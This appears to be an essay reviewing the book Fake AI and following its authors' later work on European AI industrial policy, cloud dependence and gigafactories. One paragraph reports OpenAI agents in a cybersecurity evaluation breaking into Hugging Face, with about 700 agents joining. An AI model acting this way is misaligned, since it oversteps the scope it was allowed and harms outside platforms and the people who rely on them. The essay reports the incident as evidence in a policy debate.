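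In January 2017, James Vincent, a reporter at *The Verge*, received a press release for the world's first toothbrush with artificial intelligence. Its sensors recorded when, for how long and roughly where its owner brushed, and an app advised brushing more or less. The makers had announced a nearly identical product in 2014, calling it "smart". Vincent wrote a post of barely 300 words, with "embedded AI" in quotation marks and the word "claims" in the headline, but was annoyed that he had covered it at all. He came to feel that all such coverage, critical or credulous, added to the confusion about what AI is.

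The artist Alexander Reben writes about cherry-picking, which means showing only a system's best outputs. He trained a model on fortune cookie messages and had his favourite outputs baked into real cookies, including "I am a bad situation". He left out others, including "You will be out of an ox". This is normal practice for an artist, but a company that does the same in a demonstration without disclosing it misleads investors about how well its product works.

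Crofton Black, an investigative writer, finds precedents in medieval fables. In one, a talking head tells Gerbert of Aurillac that he will not die before visiting Jerusalem, and he dies soon after visiting a church of that name in Rome.

### Automating the wrong thing

Andrew Strait sometimes wished that a machine could do his job as a content moderator. In 2020, Facebook boasted that its automated tools had found 94.7 per cent of the hate speech it removed in the third quarter, without waiting for a complaint. But that percentage leaves out any hate speech Facebook didn't remove. If users had posted 10,000 hateful messages and Facebook had removed only 1,000, it could have reported the same figure as long as its tools had found 947 of those 1,000.

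The pandemic was a better test of whether software could moderate content alone. Facebook and YouTube did not trust their contract moderators to work from home, so they left many decisions to software. Strait reports that removals of child exploitation and self-harm material on Facebook fell by at least 40 per cent, while appeals against wrongful removals rose sharply on YouTube. This is good evidence that the software could not yet replace moderators, though it may still have helped them. Strait would rather platforms limited their size, stopped rewarding whatever spreads fastest, employed moderators properly and consulted them on design.

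Tulsi Parida and Aparna Ashok worry about AI that might work very well. In early 2020, one of India's largest conglomerates announced a platform to advise farmers and connect them with suppliers. The company also owned the country's largest supermarket chain and a leading telecoms business, so farmers could end up using its app and network to sell crops to its shops. Later that year, the government passed three laws deregulating agriculture without consulting farmers, who responded with enormous protests. Parliament repealed the laws in November 2021. Parida and Ashok connect the episode with *jugaad*, the Indian tradition of cheap improvised solutions, which they think becomes dangerous at the scale of AI. Their evidence supports an argument about monopoly better than one about AI, since the same concerns would apply if the platform used no AI.

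Favour Borokini and Ridwan Oloyede describe financial apps in Nigeria, where about 60 per cent of adults have no bank account. Lenders promise to include these people, and judge them by phone data such as text messages, contacts and location. Someone who cannot afford a smartphone has no such data and may rank as a bad risk. Borokini and Oloyede cite a study of 22 lending apps by Tech Hive Advisory, a firm that Oloyede co-founded. Seven disclosed that they used AI to judge creditworthiness, but only one mentioned profiling in its privacy notice, as Nigerian law requires. These figures are evidence of secrecy, but they don't show whether the apps exclude poor people or leave them worse off. Showing that would require comparing the people the apps reject with those whom banks were already rejecting.

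Serena Dokuaa Oduro, a policy researcher, offers questions for judging any AI system, including whether it improves Black women's well-being and whether it is less biased than a Black feminist.

### Harvey's limit on face images

Adam Harvey proposes a legal cap on the resolution of face images used for mass surveillance. He starts from the fact that computers have no single definition of a face. The first widely used face detector, introduced in 2001, worked with squares of 24 by 24 pixels, and a later one with 80 by 80. Newer ones find faces less than 20 pixels high. Identifying a face takes more detail than finding one. Under guidance for passport photographs, the pupils should be at least 120 pixels apart, and Clearview, which sells face recognition to police, claimed to use 110 by 110 pixels for a face.

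At low resolution, different people start to look the same. In an experiment that Harvey cites, recognition performance fell by 15 to 20 per cent when researchers shrank the images from 224 by 224 pixels to 14 by 14. The experiment's dataset contained only 530 people, and a larger one would contain many more lookalikes. Harvey estimates that police who searched a database of millions with a 14 by 14 pixel image would get thousands or tens of thousands of possible matches, too many to check by hand.

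Enhancing a single image would not get round the limit. In 2020, researchers at Duke University presented PULSE, a program that turns a 16 by 16 pixel image into a detailed face. Given a small picture of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a light-skinned man. Many different faces shrink to the same small image, so the program has to invent the details that would distinguish them. Video is a bigger problem, because each frame captures the face slightly differently and software can combine the frames to recover real detail. Harvey partly anticipates this by saying that the law should also specify the number of images and the length of the recording.

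Better models are a more serious problem for the proposal, because lawmakers would have to keep revising the pixel threshold as models improve. Even a 14 by 14 image has 196 pixels, which is enough for vastly more different pictures than there are people. Recognition fails mainly because a change in light or angle can alter a small image more than a change of person does. A model that allows for light and angle better will recognise more people from the same pixels, and researchers already have a dataset for studying faces of about 20 by 16 pixels.

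The limit would also give little protection when police have other information. Suppose a blurred image matches 10,000 people in a database of five million, or one in 500. If phone records place 1,000 people from the database at a protest, only about two of them would be expected to match by chance.

Poor images also don't necessarily stop police from searching. Raji and colleagues quote a report that police in Las Vegas used "non-suitable" images in almost half of their face searches in one year. Under Harvey's limit, officers like these might accuse more of the wrong people. It would be safer to apply the limit to the cameras that film crowds, so that nobody has a detailed image to misuse, and to ban searches with poor images.

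### City registers

Fieke Jansen and Corinne Cath criticise algorithmic registers, a remedy that Amsterdam and Helsinki introduced in September 2020. These are public websites listing the algorithms a city uses. Each city's register had five entries, mostly for services such as libraries, parking and crowd management. Neither listed known uses in welfare or policing. Amsterdam's entry on crowd monitoring left out the facial recognition trials that police were running in the same places.

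Luciano Floridi, a prominent AI ethics scholar, had welcomed the registers in a journal editorial just over two weeks after their launch. Jansen and Cath say he saw them as a solution to many problems of AI governance, including public accountability and trust. They reply that a voluntary list lets officials choose what to reveal, and that it comes after the city has decided to use a system, too late for residents to discuss whether it should.

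Floridi's side of the argument is stronger than it looks from five entries. In Michigan, lawyers challenging the fraud findings discovered that the state had no evidence for them, and a public description of MiDAS's rules could have exposed the problem much sooner. But an agency eager to collect penalties would have had little reason to publish one voluntarily, so registration needs to be compulsory.

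Governments have since moved some way towards that. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. The EU's AI Act requires public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems, including those that decide who gets welfare benefits. But it keeps entries on policing, migration and border control in a section closed to the public, so the most serious gap that Jansen and Cath found in 2020 will partly remain.

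### The forecasts

In her introduction, Kaltheuner wrote, "We are not heading towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)," and placed AI on the downward slope of its hype cycle. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, public interest and investment rose steeply.

Narayanan told Kaltheuner that expecting current progress to lead to AGI was as absurd as building ever taller ladders to reach the moon. He argued that AGI would take something fundamentally new because it is not specific to one task. Reben drew the same contrast between software that spots a stop sign and an AGI that could also run the car company and write flawless poetry.

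AI is no longer so specialised. By late 2026, a single general-purpose model could write essays and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such models were also doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. General-purpose models are not yet as good as people at every intellectual task, but Kaltheuner's statement about AI's direction now looks wrong. Narayanan's request that journalists never credit AI with a discovery has also become harder to follow.

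Forecasters still disagree about timing. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

Narayanan's later position is mostly about how quickly AI will change society. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Rapid automation of ordinary offices and hospitals would refute this view, but a model that proves theorems does not.

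Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", arguing that a system must work before it can work too well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The incident makes it hard to call the fear premature. It also suggests that Raji and colleagues were wrong to treat faulty AI and loss of control as alternatives, because a system can be both very capable and badly controlled.

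Aidan Peppin, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, worries about an AI winter, a period when confidence and funding collapse. He compares AI with nuclear power, which governments promoted with extravagant promises in the 1950s and which lost public support and investment after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. He warns that useful AI could suffer too if the industry ignores public anger about harmful algorithms. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes several cycles of optimism and disappointment in AI since the 1950s, and lists conversational companions among the technologies that had proved harder to build than expected.

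Conversational companions have since become common, and no AI winter has come. Peppin was right that public resistance would grow. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Peppin had expected faulty and unfair algorithms to turn people against AI, but opponents of the data centres cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

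Progress in AI also weakens part of Strait's case. He wrote that moderation software could not tell whether a post containing a racial slur came from an attacker or a victim, but language models are now much better at interpreting context. His objection to platforms' secret rules does not depend on the software's accuracy. A better model also would not help a Nigerian whom lenders reject for not owning a smartphone, or a Michigan resident whose unanswered questionnaire the state treats as fraud.

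## Work on AI policy after the book, 2021–2026

Raji and Narayanan both expanded their parts of *Fake AI* into longer works. Francis Hunger raised a friendly objection to Kaltheuner's introduction in *Unhype Artificial 'Intelligence'!* (2023), written for a project at two German art institutions. She had written that computer scientists can define AI precisely and point out that most of it is machine learning, while for the public the term has "taken on a meaning of its own". Hunger mostly agrees, but he thinks the scientists' vocabulary misleads people too. Words such as "intelligence", "learning" and "neural" compare a program to a person or a brain, and they are used in the research itself as well as in its publicity.

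Hunger traces the problem to 1956, when John McCarthy, who organised the Dartmouth workshop on the subject, preferred "artificial intelligence" to the drier "automata studies". Hunger would replace AI with "automated pattern recognition", machine learning with "machine conditioning" and neural networks with "weighted networks". His best argument is that nobody would write a headline asking whether statistics can be creative, though people ask this about AI.

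These names avoid suggesting a mind, but today they would lead readers to underestimate the software. Someone told that pattern recognition software had broken into Hugging Face would have a poor idea of what it could do. Hunger also says that machines cannot learn because learning requires a self and consciousness, which settles the question by definition. By "learning", computer scientists usually mean only that a program gets better at a task with experience, and they can check that without deciding whether it is conscious. Kaltheuner's narrower complaint, that companies use the word "AI" to borrow the reputation of other people's research, doesn't depend on this dispute.

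The bookshop After 8 Books lists a 2024 edition of *Fake AI* at €27, out of stock. The listing may refer to a later printing or give the wrong date. Sales are a poor measure of how many people have read the book, since the PDF is free.

### From the European AI Fund to Human Rights Watch

Birhane had complained in the book that the people who debunk bad AI often have precarious jobs. Kaltheuner had a chance to address that problem in her next post, as founding director of the philanthropic European AI Fund (now the European AI and Society Fund). She also served as a special adviser to a vice-president of the European Commission. Her biographies do not include the vice-president's name or the subject of her advice, so the appointment is evidence of her standing in Brussels but does not show that she influenced the AI Act.

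Both posts came before she became the first director of technology and human rights at Human Rights Watch, where she was publishing by May 2022. "How Data Targets People Seeking Abortion" appeared on 5 May, three days after a leaked draft showed that the US Supreme Court was preparing to end the constitutional right to abortion. An interview about Elon Musk and Twitter followed five days later. She published "Where Are the Techno-Democracies?" in October and wrote about Twitter's suspension of journalists in December. These subjects are closer to her work at Privacy International than to *Fake AI*, because they concern companies that hold personal data or control where people talk, whether or not their technology works. Her later writing on AI is also mostly about corporate power.

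### What the money is for

By 2024 Kaltheuner was leading work on Europe and global governance at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, according to re:publica. She worked mainly on AI industrial policy, the use of public investment, procurement and regulation to build up a domestic AI industry. That September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness. According to the AI Now Institute, he called for up to €800 billion a year in extra investment across the economy and for a new competition policy.

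The institute replied in October 2024 with *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy*, a collection whose opening chapter Kaltheuner wrote with Leevi Saari, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. The collection argued that "competitiveness" and "sovereignty" were too poorly defined to justify large sums. It called on Europe to decide first what kind of digital future it wanted, what part AI should play in it and who would have a say. One chapter, by Kim van Sparrentak (a Green member of the European Parliament) and Simona de Heer, proposed using public procurement to change the market.

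In *Public Interest AI for Europe*, the institute connected this argument to the failures that *Fake AI* had described. It warned that industrial policy could strengthen AI monopolies, and that governments adopting AI everywhere would waste money and violate rights. Its examples were a dysfunctional system in Danish child protection and the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. These are good reasons to test a system before using it on poor families, but not to avoid building data centres, because well-tested models need computing power as much as faulty ones do.

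In November 2024 Kaltheuner and Saari launched a newsletter, the *EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor*, and she gave expert evidence in Geneva on how the UN's principles on business and human rights apply to AI companies. In December she wrote an article for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung on what the Commission's new interest in industrial policy meant for Green and left-of-centre parties. The same month she began a monthly column for the German edition of *MIT Technology Review*.

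Her first column was about Silicon Valley's power merging with that of the American state, which she thought could become the ultimate test for Europe's digital future. In February 2025 she wrote about the AfD, Germany's far-right party, which imagined replacing migrants with AI. Kaltheuner called its programme inhumane and "completely incoherent". The programme is a clear case of techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve political problems. Her April column was about Europe's dependence on American cloud companies.

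In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheaply trained model. Kaltheuner was in Brussels that week and found that many people there felt Europe could now compete. She and Saari disagreed in the newsletter, arguing that cheaper training would not end the concentration of power in the AI market. So far they have been right. Almost two years later, the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese.

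When the Commission published a strategy for applying AI in October 2025, Kaltheuner praised it for recognising Europe's structural dependence but asked whether it was worth redirecting €1 billion of existing funds to AI.

### Lovable and its suppliers

By 2026 Kaltheuner was a senior adviser to AI Now and had founded a consulting firm, new possible, whose clients include governments, foundations and companies. Her May 2026 biography for re:publica lists two books, *Fake AI* and a German one on data and justice. It doesn't mention an announced Oxford University Press book on technological injustice, which suggests that the book had not been published. However, her 2024 biography listed the same two books, so the list may be out of date.

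In June she and Saari began a series for the website Tech Policy Press. As they write in *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* (2026), European policy assumes that what is good for European AI companies is good for Europe. They set out to test this assumption by looking at who supplies these companies and where their revenue goes.

*Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (2026) uses Lovable as its main example, a Stockholm company founded in 2023 and valued at $6.6 billion. Customers describe a website or app in ordinary language, and Lovable's software builds it by sending their requests to models made by Anthropic and Google. In June, Lovable announced a deal that would increase its use of Google's cloud fivefold. Google's investment arm had led Lovable's latest funding round.

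Kaltheuner and Saari see three dangers in this arrangement. The first is that a supplier can become a competitor. In April, images posted on X appeared to show Anthropic building a similar app-making tool into its own chatbot, and weeks later it launched a legal product that competed with several of its customers. The second is loss of control, since a supplier can change its prices or model overnight. The third is that much of the revenue goes to American companies.

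A hypothetical start-up shows how the last two combine. It earns €100, pays €50 for models and cloud services, spends €40 on everything else and keeps €10. If the price of models and cloud services rises by a fifth, the start-up loses its entire profit unless it can charge its own customers more. The Commission's count of 4,100 European AI start-ups, together worth €161 billion, would not show this weakness.

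Start-ups do have some protection. If they can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no supplier can charge them much more than the difference in quality is worth. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months behind the best proprietary ones. Kaltheuner and Saari call this the most serious counterargument. They reply that the few laboratories that release large open-weight models could stop, and that running the models still takes expensive computers. The first point is weaker, because a laboratory that stops publishing new models cannot take back the copies people already have.

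They also compare Lovable with Spotify, which rents its cloud infrastructure, pays most of its revenue to rights holders and has fought Apple for years over fees. The comparison supports their claim that commercial success does not bring independence. But it also shows that a dependent company can last a long time and grow very large, an outcome many governments would happily accept.

A larger gap in their accounting is that they follow the revenue of AI companies, while much of the benefit of a technology goes to the people who use it. If a bakery in Malmö builds a website for €25 instead of paying a designer €2,000, it saves €1,975 even if the whole €25 goes to California, though the designer loses the work. *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, argues more generally that Europe can gain most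 from good regulation and from adopting the best AI available anywhere, rather than from developing its own.

### DeepL and the cloud

DeepL, a translation company from Cologne, looks like a counterexample to Lovable. It trains its own models and advertised that it processed customers' data on its own servers in Europe. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would no longer always do so, because it was partnering with Amazon's cloud business.

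Many people saw DeepL's decision as a betrayal. Kaltheuner and Saari, in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (2026), argue that the company had little choice. Multinational customers want the same service everywhere, and live voice translation is awkward if each sentence has to travel to Sweden and back. Building data centres around the world would have meant heavy borrowing just before a planned stock market listing. Amazon also runs a marketplace where large companies already buy software. This explanation is plausible, but it is Kaltheuner and Saari's reconstruction of DeepL's motives, and they admit that part of it is only likely.

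The wider evidence of dependence is strong. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the European cloud market, according to The Irish Times' *Can Europe break free of American tech supremacy?* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinationals, examined 12 AI start-ups and found that nine hosted their models on those three companies' platforms. The sample is small, and a start-up on Amazon's platform can also sell elsewhere. The European Parliament's choice of a model for its digital archives is stronger evidence. It picked Anthropic's Claude, but it could choose only among models available through Amazon, which already held an EU contract.

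Kaltheuner and Saari's most useful distinction is between training a model and running it (inference). Training takes a huge number of the latest chips in one place for a limited time. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and needs computers near users that can respond immediately. Europe's plans had concentrated on training, so a model trained on European public computers could end up running on an American cloud. Kaltheuner and Saari call the failure to plan for this "handover blindness".

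European cloud companies find it hard to fill the gap. They can't get the leading proprietary models, and a large open-weight model ties up expensive chips even when no customers are using it. Amazon can use idle chips for its own work, but a smaller company has to pay for them anyway. In June 2026 the largest model offered by IONOS, a German provider, had last led its field in mid-2024. France's Scaleway offered one that had been close to the frontier in late 2025.

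Loosening regulation would not solve this problem, since a lighter AI Act would hardly have given DeepL a European cloud company with servers on every continent. A 2025 issue of the newsletter, credited to Saari and AI Now but not to Kaltheuner, described the "simplification" of the AI Act as a playbook for hollowing it out. In 2026 Kaltheuner and Saari listed deregulation among the measures politicians hoped would help them escape American technology companies, and argued that those efforts kept failing because of the market.

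### The case for building quickly

On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. It offered up to €10 billion in EU and national money and expected another €20 billion from private investors. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives the number of sites as at least seven, while ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) gives it as up to seven. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had already argued in a speech that "a European AI is essential for our future independence". Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes and questions the speech.

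The Austrian notice says that start-ups, universities and public bodies will be able to use the gigafactories for inference as well as training, which partly answers Kaltheuner and Saari. But they had also predicted that only the leading American laboratories would have enough demand to fill European inference centres, and that Europe would therefore end up subsidising those laboratories. As evidence, they cite the only data centre in the European Investment Fund's infrastructure portfolio, which is in Italy and relies on large AI companies as its main customers.

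Even a data centre full of American customers could be useful in an emergency, because Europeans can download an open-weight model in hours but would still need computers to run it. *The AI Gigafactory*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, estimates that the gigafactories will start operating in 2028 at the earliest, and warns that chips bought now may be outdated by then. That is a good reason to order the chips late and to start early on the buildings and power lines, which take years to build and age much more slowly.

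Europe experienced such an emergency on a small scale in mid-June 2026. Kaltheuner and Saari describe how the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its most advanced models. The Al Habtoor Research Centre's *European Tech Sovereignty* mentions only one of these models, Mythos. It adds that Anthropic switched Mythos off for everybody, including Americans, and that the episode lasted only days. The Oxford Internet Institute concluded from the episode that frontier AI differs from printing or email because a gatekeeper can withdraw it.

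The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also wants Europe to issue data centre permits faster and expand its electricity grid. But it opposes excluding cloud providers because they are American, and wants Europe to strengthen its place within a Western system for controlling advanced AI. The June order raises doubts about that last recommendation, because it affected Europeans even though they are allies.

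How much any of this matters depends on how capable AI becomes. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario published that month, describes a Europe that fails to respond to the AI revolution and can no longer pay for its welfare states or shape its own future. If AI will soon do most expert work, losing access to it even briefly would be like losing electricity, and €10 billion of public money is a modest amount to spend on protecting against that. If its effects take decades, Europe can keep renting the best models and spend the money on something else.

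Kaltheuner has been sceptical of AI's abilities. In November 2025 she endorsed a Bluesky post that dismissed fears of a broad "AI jobs apocalypse" on the grounds that AI was too unreliable for work that demands accuracy or empathy. Programming and mathematics both demand accuracy, and within a year AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and proving major theorems. Her articles with Saari are more cautious. They describe AI's future path as uncertain and leave open whether Europe should build its own AI, and how much. That is reasonable for a study of markets, but a government deciding on a gigafactory has to put some probability on very capable AI, because the computers will take years to build.
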